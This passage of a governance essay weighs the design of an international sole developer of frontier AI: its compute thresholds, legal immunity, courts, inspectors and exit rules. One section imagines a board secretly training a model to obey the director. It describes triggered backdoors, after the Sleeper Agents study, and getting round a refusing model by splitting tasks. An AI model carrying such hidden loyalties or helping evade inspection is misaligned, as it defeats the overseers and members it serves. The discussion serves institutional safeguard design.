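Only the restriction of research would clearly need an amendment. Parliaments would ratify the monopoly at the start, but the body could gain most of its later powers through board decisions and contracts that no parliament would have to approve.

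### From training runs to chips and research

A ban on outside training works only if members know where the chips are, which is why the MAGIC proposal already includes a chip directory and export controls. A body that tracks chips would then take an interest in research, because better methods achieve the same result with fewer chips. Peter Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that if dangerous AI needs less computation, nations may be unable to monitor all the relevant hardware. He adds that researchers need computation to test new methods, so restricting chips may also slow the research. A body worried about better methods would therefore have another reason to tighten its control of chips.

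Control of research could extend to individual methods. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* expects inspectors of medium-sized training runs to use something like a whitelist. Developers could use methods that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would flag anything invented later. A university that found a better way to train a translation model would then need an inspector's permission to use it.

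Officials could also use the threshold for purposes the founders never discussed. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, but mentions that someone worried about unemployment might set the threshold so low that nobody could train a model better than existing ones. A board that lowered the threshold for this reason would be making employment policy without amending the treaty.

### When a fixed compute threshold has to fall

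A compute threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it starts at *C* and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold must be *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years to keep outsiders at the same level of capability.

The newest published estimate of *g*, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. It combines three estimates for training with one for running finished models, which Tadepalli treats as the primary evidence. Estimates for training alone can be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

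The "Intelsat for AGI" draft sets the initial threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs about $1 million, so a run at the initial threshold would cost about $1 billion at the same price per operation.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold after three years | Threshold after five years | Cost of a run at the five-year threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Tadepalli, low) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | about $120 million |
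| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli, central) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | about $10 million |
| 7.5-fold (Tadepalli, high) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | about $40,000 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²² | about $10,000 |

At first, the threshold would affect only the few companies that can spend $1 billion on a training run. On the central estimate, it would also affect start-ups, national laboratories and the richest universities after five years. By the sixth year, the threshold would have fallen to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ordinary research grant could pay for a prohibited training run within five years. Cheaper chips would bring more people under the restriction. The body's official task would still be to keep outsiders below a certain level of capability, but it would have authority over thousands of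 organisations instead of a handful.

The calculation may overstate what small developers could achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the main inventions of recent years help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP the improvement might have been only 20-fold. However, the experiments behind this finding were far smaller than the training runs a treaty would regulate.

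Small developers can learn from large ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls 20-fold each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Developers catch up this quickly partly because they can use a strong model to generate training data for a smaller one. If a sole developer shared its best models widely, it would help outsiders match them and would then have to lower its threshold faster. It would therefore have a safety reason to restrict who used its models.

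Past rates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's base models' errors in predicting text have been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Larger training runs also reduce errors, so this is not a direct measure of efficiency.

Regulators could base limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, instead of on computation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use it for shared safety standards. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*,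 estimates that published reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity have still improved about half as fast as the best published models overall. A body that began by limiting perplexity would soon have reason to ask for authority over later training too.

Members could keep the threshold higher by banning research into more efficient training, as Scher and colleagues propose. The body would then have authority over more scientists instead of more companies. Members could also let outsiders gradually catch up, which would keep the body's authority limited but give up part of the monopoly.

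A schedule fixed in the treaty would give officials less discretion, but nobody knows what schedule to choose. After three years, the thresholds implied by 2.5-fold and tenfold annual improvements differ by a factor of 64. Drafters have therefore left the thresholds adjustable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers must follow safety regulations, but it treats both as starting points. At MIRI's price, a 10²¹ FLOP training run costs about $1,000. A parliament that ratified such a treaty would approve a procedure for deciding whom to regulate without knowing whom it would eventually cover.

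### Access, income and advice

The body would also have power over people who have never trained a model. Forethought wants an international project to be able to ban particularly dangerous uses of AI, and to speed up uses with less economic or military value. Few people would object to a ban on designing biological weapons, but the project could also refuse to let its models help with police surveillance, election campaigns or new weapons. National governments normally decide these matters.

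The body would gain further influence if it could attach conditions to the income it distributes. Intelsat for AGI would attach only narrow conditions to the equity it gives countries in good standing. If a later board also required respect for human rights or cooperation on tax, a government that received a tenth of its revenue from the project might have to comply.

Governments might also come to rely on the project's advice. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note by William MacAskill, lists kinds of AI that could help people cope with rapid change, including systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding agreements both sides would welcome. MacAskill suggests that governments could pay companies to build these systems or have an international project build them. Ministers could still reject the advice, but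 after ten years of relying on the project's forecasts, a finance ministry might have few economists left who could check them. A government might also use the project's AI to assess a proposal to give the project more power.

Governments would find it harder to stop depending on the project for defence. If its models alone could find certain software flaws, governments would need its help to protect their power grids and military networks. To provide it, the project's staff would have to learn where each member was vulnerable. The project would then have considerable influence over matters beyond AI, which is the third mark of a de facto world government, even if its officials had only ever done what governments asked.

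### How other international organisations grew

The political scientist Ernst Haas described a similar process in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958). In 1952 six countries placed their coal and steel industries under the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community. Haas observed that a common market in steel was hard to run while railway charges, taxes and wages remained national matters, because these affected the price of steel. Businesses, unions and officials who benefited from the common market therefore had reason to want common policies in related fields. Haas called this process "spillover". In 1957 the same six countries agreed to create a general common market and an atomic energy community.

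Spillover from training to chips and then to research would be at least as natural. But these larger powers came from new treaties that governments signed and parliaments ratified, not from the High Authority acting alone. When the High Authority asked for emergency powers during a coal crisis in 1959, governments refused. Haas later accepted that the theory had paid too little attention to national leaders such as Charles de Gaulle, who withdrew French ministers from European meetings for months in 1965.

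In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore put more weight on the organisations' own staff. They argue that international bureaucracies have power because people trust their expertise and let them define problems. The International Monetary Fund began by helping countries with temporary shortages of foreign currency. Its economists came to believe that domestic policies caused the shortages, so they made its loans conditional on changes to budgets and subsidies. When programmes failed, the economists often concluded that the Fund had to address more of the economy. An AI laboratory's staff could reason the same way. If they traced dangerous abilities to certain kinds of training data, they would probably ask for authority over data.

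International law can make it easier for a development body to take on new powers. In 1948 an assassin killed Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine, and the UN asked the International Court of Justice whether it could claim compensation, a power its Charter did not expressly grant. In the *Reparation for Injuries* opinion (1949), the Court advised that it could, because an organisation has powers that arise "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The judges denied that this made the UN a "super-State". Judge Green Hackworth dissented, arguing that implied powers should come only from powers the Charter expressly gave.

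Lawyers for a sole developer could argue that a duty to prevent outside frontier training implies a power to inspect chips, because the developer could not prevent such training without inspections. A power to forbid scientists to publish would be much harder to imply. The doctrine of implied powers has limits. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons because the question fell outside the organisation's functions. Founders could also state in the treaty that the body has no implied powers, but the treaty would then need an amendment whenever they had overlooked an essential power.

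The World Bank expanded mostly by reinterpreting its task. Its first loan, in 1947, helped France rebuild after the war. Its charter forbids it to interfere in members' political affairs, but in 1990 its chief lawyer advised that it could consider how well a country was governed where this affected the economy. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director, argued in *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001) that the Bank had taken on so many goals that it was hard to manage. Member governments and campaigners had asked for many of them. The Bank's wider mission did not make it a world government, because countries that did not need its money could ignore it. Countries could not ignore a body that controlled something they all needed and nobody else could lawfully produce.

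### Organisations that stayed small or shrank

These organisations are famous partly because they grew, so they are a biased sample. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classed only about 52% of the economic organisations she examined as alive and functioning. Another 38% were "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals, and about 10% were essentially dead. A new international organisation is therefore at least as likely to become irrelevant as to become too powerful.

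Euratom, the atomic energy community that European governments created in 1957, is a useful comparison. It formally owned the fissile material in its members' civilian nuclear industries, and its supply agency had the exclusive right to make contracts for nuclear fuel, but it never dominated the industry. France had its own nuclear programme, other countries bought American reactor designs, and by the late 1960s members could not agree on a long-term research budget. Members had kept their own engineers and companies, so they could do without Euratom.

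The Universal Postal Union has helped countries deliver one another's mail since 1874. Its remit has stayed narrow because doing this well has rarely required power over anything else.

Members can also weaken or disable an organisation. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, lost more than a fifth of its regular budget when the United States stopped paying in 2011. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges. In both cases one powerful member was willing to go without the organisation's services, or at least to let others go without them.

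### Whether the usual limits would hold

International organisations usually depend on their members for money, force and much of their expertise, and a sole developer of frontier AI would at first do the same. It would probably stop depending on them for expertise first, because the ban would force researchers who wanted to work on frontier AI to join the body, leaving members with fewer experts of their own. After ten years, governments might be assessing its requests with the help of officials it had trained and AI it had built. Members could resist this by maintaining national laboratories that work just below the ban's threshold, sending staff to the body for fixed terms and running its models on their own computers.

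Members' control over the body's money might last longer. The body could sell access to its AI and stop needing contributions, but an independent income does not always lead an organization to expand its role. The World Intellectual Property Organization earns more than nine-tenths of its income from fees, mostly for international patent applications, and has kept to intellectual property. Its members approve its budget. A treaty could similarly require members to vote on a sole developer's spending, and could also send its revenue to them. But threatening to withhold money works only while members can manage without the service. If hospitals and tax offices ran on the body's AI, governments would hurt themselves by cutting its budget.

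Of the three limits, governments' military advantage would probably last longest, because soldiers can occupy a data centre without understanding the models inside. But it too would weaken if armies came to use the body's AI for planning or cyber defence. Members could preserve all three limits for longer by keeping older systems in working order and practising with them regularly, which would also show whether they could still manage if they shut the body down.

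### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

MacAskill proposes a smaller monopoly, covering only training runs that both exceed the compute threshold and aim to produce AI with certain dangerous abilities. The most important is the ability to meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, because this could turn a small lead into a decisive advantage. Another is the ability to produce potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes.

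Forethought describes two ways to regulate companies' AI training. Trusted companies could apply for permission for each large training run, accept oversight and agree not to advance the automation of AI research. Alternatively, companies could train without permission but be legally forbidden to produce a model with the prohibited ability. MacAskill considers licensing more restrictive and simple prohibition riskier. The project could test models at intervals during training or place supervisors in the companies. MacAskill thinks companies would have little reason to cheat, since they could make large profits from permitted AI and cheating would put their right to train more models at risk.

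The proposal would reduce several of the pressures described above. Outsiders would have their own advanced AI, so they would depend less on the project for advice and income, and their engineers would keep much of their expertise. Companies and excluded countries would also have less reason to oppose the monopoly.

But it would replace a number with a judgement. A reader of MacAskill's note objected that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. MacAskill replied that governments prohibit financial fraud without listing every form of it. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because courts usually judge fraud afterwards, while a licensing officer would have to predict what a model could do. Models that are good at writing software are also among the industry's most valuable products and already speed up AI research, so an official's interpretation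 of "meaningfully" could determine whether a company was allowed to sell its best model.

MacAskill also acknowledges that the list might omit a dangerous ability, or that somebody might later give a permitted model one by fine-tuning it. Either risk would give the project a reason to lengthen its list or supervise fine-tuning. His case for enforcement also relies on a compute threshold high enough to affect only a handful of companies. If the threshold had to fall as quickly as in the calculation above, the project would need supervisors in many more places, though it could license most harmless work quickly.

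The founders could keep the mandate small by letting the project restrict dangerous abilities while leaving other organisations to build the helpful ones. MacAskill suggests grants, prizes and advance commitments to buy useful systems. Governments could fund these themselves, so that the project did not become their main adviser as well as their supplier. They could also have separate bodies set thresholds and distribute income. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI governance will develop in roughly this way, with several institutions and none in charge of the others. It warns that such arrangements can leave gaps, duplicate work and let countries choose whichever forum suits them. Separate bodies would restrain the sole developer only if they had their own experts and could check its claims without relying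 on its AI.

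## Oversight, courts and democratic accountability

A narrow mandate restrains a sole developer only if someone can enforce it. National developers already answer to many people. If an American AI company harms someone, the victim can sue, Congress can change the law, a newspaper can publish leaked documents and customers can move to a competitor. Foreign governments can ban its products or back a rival. A sole developer would have no competitors and, if every state joined, no foreign rivals. No legislature would have authority over it unless the treaty created one. Journalists could still investigate, but they would find few sources in a laboratory like MAGIC, where staff could go to prison for revealing secrets. Courts would still exist, but by default most could not hear a case against the developer.

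### Immunity from national courts

Governments usually give an international organisation immunity from lawsuits so that its host country cannot control it through local judges. The founding treaty, national law or an agreement with the host country determines how far the immunity goes. The United Nations has one of the broadest immunities. A 1946 convention protects it from "every form of legal process" unless it waives its immunity, and in return requires it to provide another way to settle private disputes.

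The UN did not give victims of Haiti's cholera epidemic a way to settle their claims. The outbreak began in October 2010 after sewage from a base of Nepalese UN peacekeepers contaminated a river, and it killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN's agreement with Haiti called for a claims commission, but nobody set one up. When about 5,000 victims asked for compensation, the UN replied in 2013 that it could not receive their claims because they would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York and lost. In August 2016 an American appeals court confirmed that the UN kept its immunity even if it had failed to offer another remedy. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that December and presented a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims, but governments contributed only a small fraction of the money.

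In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), fishermen and farmers from Gujarat, India, sued the World Bank Group's lender to private companies over a coal-fired power plant it had financed with a $450 million loan. They sued in Washington, where the corporation has its headquarters, and alleged that the plant had polluted their air, land and water. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but the United States has since allowed lawsuits against foreign governments over their commercial activities. The Supreme Court ruled seven to one that international organisations have only this narrower immunity. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

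*Jam* would be of little use against a sole developer whose founders wanted to shield it from lawsuits. The Supreme Court pointed out that the American rule is only a default, and that an organisation's charter can specify a different level of immunity. Even under the default, a judge might treat selling access to an AI model as commercial but might not treat deciding whose orders the model follows the same way.

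European judges have put some pressure on international organisations to offer an alternative to national courts. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights treated the availability of another reasonable remedy as an important factor in deciding whether to respect an organisation's immunity. But in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, who had no other way to sue the UN.

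There is a good case for giving a sole developer immunity too. Without it, a judge in the host country could order the developer to hand over its model weights, or stop a training run the host government disliked. But if the founders copied the UN's immunity without creating a court of their own, the developer could defeat almost any lawsuit from the day it opened, long before its AI made it hard to oppose in other ways.

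### Responsibility without a court

Immunity does not free an organisation from its legal obligations. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted 67 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. Under these articles, an organisation that breaks an international obligation must stop and make full reparation for the injury. It may not use its own internal rules as an excuse. For example, if a sole developer unlawfully sabotaged a data centre in a holdout state, it could not defend itself by showing that its board had followed its voting procedure.

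Under the articles, a state can also be responsible if it avoids one of its own obligations by getting an organisation to do what the state may not do. For example, a government bound by a human rights treaty could not escape it by having the sole developer's AI read its citizens' private messages. However, a state is not generally responsible for everything an organisation does just because it is a member.

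The articles are not a treaty, and they did not create a court. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice, so a government could not sue a sole developer there. The 1946 convention offers a partial way around this. If the UN and a member disagree about the UN's immunity, the UN asks the Court for an advisory opinion, which both must accept as decisive. A sole developer's treaty could include a similar clause, although the request would have to come from a UN organ or an authorized agency.

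### How an outside court checked the Security Council

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people it associated with Al-Qaida. The European Union froze his assets to carry out the sanctions. The EU's highest court could not overrule the Security Council, but in September 2008 it annulled the EU regulation as far as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had not given him the evidence against him or a chance to answer it. In 2013 the court ruled for him again and held that the EU needed at least one properly supported reason to keep somebody on the list.

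In December 2009, under pressure from rulings in cases like Kadi's, the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012.

The EU court had this influence because the Security Council cannot freeze money itself and relies on national or European authorities to do it. A sole developer would need the same authorities to enforce its ban on outside training. If it ordered a German university to stop a training run without explaining why, a European court could probably annul the measure that carried out the order. This would give the developer a strong incentive to explain itself. But a court that refused to enforce the ban might create a loophole that anyone could use, and no such ruling would govern what the developer did inside its own laboratory. Court challenges can also be slow, as Kadi waited almost seven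 years for his first victory.

### Governments and inspectors

The member governments' representatives on the board would be the most obvious overseers. They could see what the director and staff reported to them, and with enough votes they could stop a training run or dismiss the director. Forethought's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI relies almost entirely on them, since it creates no court, inspectorate or assembly to supervise the project. The treaty promises countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. But enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself.

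The board would also be remote from voters. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations are unlikely to be democratic, because citizens know too little about their decisions and have too little influence over them. A New Zealander who objected to the project's latest model would have to help elect a different government, which could then instruct its delegate to vote differently, but that delegate would hold about 2% of the votes.

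Inspectors with access to the training data, the weights and the staff could see far more than board members, but they would need power under the treaty to stop anything. In the *Jam* case, the International Finance Corporation's own watchdog had already found that the corporation supervised the power plant inadequately, but the finding did not oblige anyone to compensate the villagers.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes what inspectors of an American government project should receive, and much of this would also suit an international one. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model's effective computation grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. An internal audit team would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An engineer who disagreed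 with a decision could use a dissent channel that had to resolve the complaint, not just record it, and a representative could argue the case to keep the engineer anonymous. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

In that design the reports go to the project's leaders, a few officials in the executive branch and the project's own risk and audit teams. This works well when the leaders want to hear about danger but badly when the danger comes from the leaders themselves. A sole developer would therefore also need inspectors who did not depend on it for their pay, careers or evidence.

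In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore (2026) makes a related objection to the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September. If a company engages the evaluators and sets the risk thresholds they apply, a rival company has little reason to believe them, and a rival government has even less. Inspectors may also see a great deal and still be unable to show outsiders enough to convince them. METR's experience at Anthropic illustrates this, because the company redacted most of the most informative evidence. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting each large group of members send its own inspectors and having a court, rather than the developer, decide what must stay secret.

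### An independent court

A court created by the treaty could review the developer's decisions where national courts could not. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community worked under such a court from the start. In its first judgments, in December 1954, the court annulled part of a High Authority decision on steel prices after complaints from France and Italy. The High Authority accepted the annulment, and its successors have worked under the court ever since.

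The court would hear only the cases brought to it, so the right to sue matters as much as the court's power to give orders. If only governments could sue, each case would need a government willing to quarrel with the others. Inspectors, dissenting board members and people directly harmed by the developer should probably be able to sue too. The judges would need technical staff, access to secret evidence and the power to suspend a decision within hours while they reviewed it.

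Even a binding judgment may come too late. In April 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, under American pressure. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases against dozens of international bodies, ruled in July 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages. By then his successor had been in office for about a year. A powerful member could also disable the court by blocking the appointment of judges, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's appeals body. The treaty could prevent this by keeping judges in office until their replacements are appointed.

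### Parliaments and citizens' assemblies

The European Parliament has shown that an international assembly can bring down an executive. In 1998 Paul van Buitenen, an auditor at the European Commission, gave a member of the Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism. The Commission suspended him. A motion to dismiss the Commission failed in January 1999, but the Parliament obtained an inquiry by independent experts, and the whole Commission resigned within hours of their report in March. Van Buitenen's disclosures led to the inquiry, and its findings mattered because the Parliament could dismiss the Commission. To have a similar effect, an assembly overseeing a sole developer would need the power to dismiss the developer's leadership or control its budget.

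Directly electing such an assembly would be hard, since some member states would be dictatorships. Another method is sortition, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* defines as randomly selecting a group of citizens who represent the wider population. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested using sortition to create a global citizens' assembly that would replace OpenAI's appointed board or join it. A sole developer could have a similar assembly, sitting beside the governments' representatives.

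Landemore's September essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes that a worldwide citizens' assembly instead serve as a trusted witness in the AI race. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if he expects someone else to leave first. Likewise, companies and governments might all prefer a slower race but doubt that their rivals will slow down. Landemore and Tang conclude that the race needs verification and a witness whom every side believes. An assembly independent of both companies and governments could fill that role without putting AI under a single world power.

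If they are right, the assembly is partly an alternative to a sole developer. But the members of a sole developer would have much the same problem, because each would wonder whether the others were secretly using the laboratory for themselves. An assembly could hear from the inspectors and tell the public whether the project was keeping its promises. It could not shut anything down, and its influence would depend on governments caring about their reputations.

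Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes how the public could write a worldwide constitution for AI in three stages. AI chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, and could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, followed by a global one, would ratify or replace it over several years. No court could enforce the result, which Landemore compares to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments violate that declaration every day, but their reputations suffer when others point this out.

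The first stage is vulnerable to bias in the AI model. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, and that they tend to represent a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world. A sole developer that used its own model to summarise public opinion would also control the summary of the opinions used to judge it. Later stages, in which people answer one another directly, are meant to correct this.

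*AI and Democratic Publics* questions whether research on democracy should focus so heavily on temporary assemblies, and calls for more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Being temporary is a serious weakness for an assembly that has to confront a powerful laboratory. When a government ignores a parliament, parties and their voters may fight back, but an assembly of several hundred strangers has no such following once it disbands. A standing assembly with staggered terms would do better, though its members would still learn most of what they knew from experts. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI is trying to build local support by linking community assemblies to global deliberation.

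### Publication and the model specification

The treaty could require the developer to publish its model specification, its test results and the board's votes. Publication lets outsiders notice problems that official overseers have missed or ignored, but it can't stop the developer by itself. Some secrecy would be legitimate, because detailed test results could help someone steal the model or make a weapon. The developer could therefore hide an embarrassing fact by calling it dangerous, unless an independent reviewer checked what it withheld. The published specification might also differ from the one engineers had used.

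An AI trained to respect limits in its specification could act faster than any human overseer. Forethought's draft would forbid making the AI loyal to a single country or person. Because the AI would see every instruction it was given, it could immediately refuse an order to help with a coup and report it to the inspectors. But whoever controls the training can remove the limit. The founders would also have to avoid letting the AI overrule the board whenever it judged an order unlawful, because it might be wrong and nobody could then correct it.

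### If the board secretly changed whom the AI obeys

Suppose the published specification requires the AI to refuse to help any person or country dominate the others, but the director and a majority of the board secretly have the next model trained to obey them in everything. The model still treats everyone else as the specification promises.

#### Who would find out

The people who did the work would know first, because they would have to prepare training data, run extra training and make sure that the tests missed the result. If 50 people knew, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 64%. If AI did most of the work and only three people knew, the chance would be about 6%. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes a similar point about coups in general. Leaders have always needed other people's cooperation,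 but would not if they could replace those people with AI loyal only to them.

The AI already in use might be an obstacle to the conspirators. If it wrote most of the laboratory's code, they would need its help to train its successor, and a model that followed the published specification should refuse. They could get around a refusal by using an older model or by dividing the work into pieces that looked harmless.

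Inspectors could easily catch versions of the plan that involved replacing or altering the model after testing. They could record a cryptographic hash of the weights they tested, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and check whether it matched the hash of the model in the data centre. But a hash would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the inspectors tested it.

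Ordinary tests might also miss a model's loyalty to the director. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyal model could similarly behave normally until it received a phrase that only the director knew.

Inspectors are more likely to find a model's hidden aims if they have deeper access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the automated systems that grade AI answers, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. Inspectors of a sole developer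 should therefore have the weights and the complete training records, though conspirators with the world's best AI would probably hide a model's loyalty better than these researchers hid the aim. Citizens and most member governments would only be able to send the model questions, as the fourth team did.

#### Who could sue

Even if an engineer does tell the inspectors, Forethought's draft does not say who could rule on whether the decision was lawful. It probably would not be, because the draft requires two-thirds of the votes to change the constraints on the specification. Elsewhere, a case's chances would depend on who brought it.

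| Who brings the case | Where | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A citizen | A national court | The developer's immunity |
| A government, against the developer | International Court of Justice | The Court hears cases only between states |
| A government, against a member whose officials took part | International Court of Justice | Both states must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction |
| An engineer dismissed for speaking up | An employment tribunal | The tribunal can rule on the dismissal but not on the model |
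| A government, an inspector or an assembly | A court created by the treaty | The founders must have created it and let them sue |

The dismissed engineer's case might still make evidence public, but only the treaty's own court could order the developer to withdraw the model.

#### Who could enforce a ruling

The court would have no police. Its order might persuade the laboratory's staff to stop, especially if the treaty protected people who obeyed the court rather than the director. If the staff did not stop, governments would have to act. The host country's police could enter the building, and member governments could cut off electricity or use any shutdown switches they held. The founders could make government action more likely by having the court address its orders to the governments that control the data centres, so that each would break the law by doing nothing.

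Outside courts could help, as the EU's court did in Kadi's case. They could forbid their own countries' ministries, hospitals and armies to use the model. The conspirators would still have a loyal AI, but in far fewer places.

All of this assumes that the governments able to act are not part of the plan. If the majority on the board included the host country and the main military powers, a ruling would make public what had happened but might change nothing. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, writes that people would keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if whoever controlled it allowed them to. A court order would therefore be most useful after the secret training but before the model was first widely used. For the same reason, inspectors who looked for hidden loyalties before every release would protect members much better than a court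 that heard complaints afterwards.

### Mutual restraint and the danger of delay

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both under anarchy, where nobody restrains violence between groups, and under hierarchy, where nobody restrains the ruler. He coined the word "negarchy" for a third kind of order, in which several centres of power restrain one another. His main example is the United States between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight one another but kept their own governments and militias. The Constitution also divided federal power among separate branches so that, as James Madison argued, the ambition of officials in one branch would check the ambition of those in the others.

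Deudney has since applied the argument to the whole world. He fears that expansion into space could produce a global hierarchy, and favours mutual restraints among states that would work somewhat like a federation. Applied to a sole developer, his view would favour a joint project in which the board, the court, the inspectors and the members each held something the others needed, rather than a race between unrestrained laboratories or a single laboratory under a single board. For example, the inspectors might hold a key needed to release any new model, and the members might own the buildings. A citizens' assembly that could only publish opinions would hardly count as a centre of power in this sense.

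Superintelligence makes such a balance harder to keep. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always relied on the assumption that rulers and the people they govern have comparable mental abilities. Rost is concerned with an AI that itself holds authority, but a human board with exclusive use of a superintelligence would pose a similar problem. The board could give inspectors explanations they could not fault and find legal arguments judges could not answer. The inspectors and the court would need advanced AI of their own, on computers the board could not reach, which would disperse some of the power the monopoly was meant to concentrate.

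Others worry that a safety body with many vetoes would be too slow. Forethought counts bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, and fears that incompetence could lead to an AI takeover. Poland's parliament is a famous example of the danger of vetoes. From the 1650s, any single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments learned to bribe deputies to use this power, and the country could not reform its army or finances until it was nearly too late. By 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of its territory among themselves.

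Requiring many bodies to approve an action helps prevent harmful actions but makes urgent ones harder to take, and each side of the dispute emphasizes one of these effects. Suppose four bodies must all approve an emergency measure, and each has an independent 90% chance of approving a good one in time. The chance that all four do so is only about 66%. But if each has an independent 50% chance of noticing an abuse, the chance that at least one notices it is about 94%.

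The safer voting rule, which requires broad agreement to proceed but lets a minority stop the work, would suit these bodies too. Any one of them could halt a training run for a few days, and the halt would then end unless the court or the board extended it. The time limit would make bribing one of them less useful. Fast reporting also helps, without taking power from anyone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

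Some emergencies require action rather than a halt. If someone stole a model and used it to attack water systems, the developer might have to release defensive software within hours. The treaty could let the director do this alone, subject to review and automatic expiry, as with the thirty-day emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. But a director who wanted more power would have reason to declare emergencies. The treaty should therefore list the director's emergency powers. These should not include changing whose instructions the AI follows, because no plausible attack would require it.

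## Leaving the arrangement, ending it, and refusing to join

When votes, courts and inspectors have all failed a member of a sole developer, the member can still try to leave. Most organisations easily survive a member's departure, but if members of a sole developer can leave and build their own frontier AI, the monopoly lasts only as long as every member capable of building it wants the monopoly to continue.

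### The law on leaving a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for leaving a treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

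Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" has no exit clause, so Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would apply. A member that wanted to leave could point out that the draft describes itself as an interim arrangement and that Intelsat, its model, allowed members to withdraw. The other members could reply that a monopoly makes little sense if its members may leave and compete with it.

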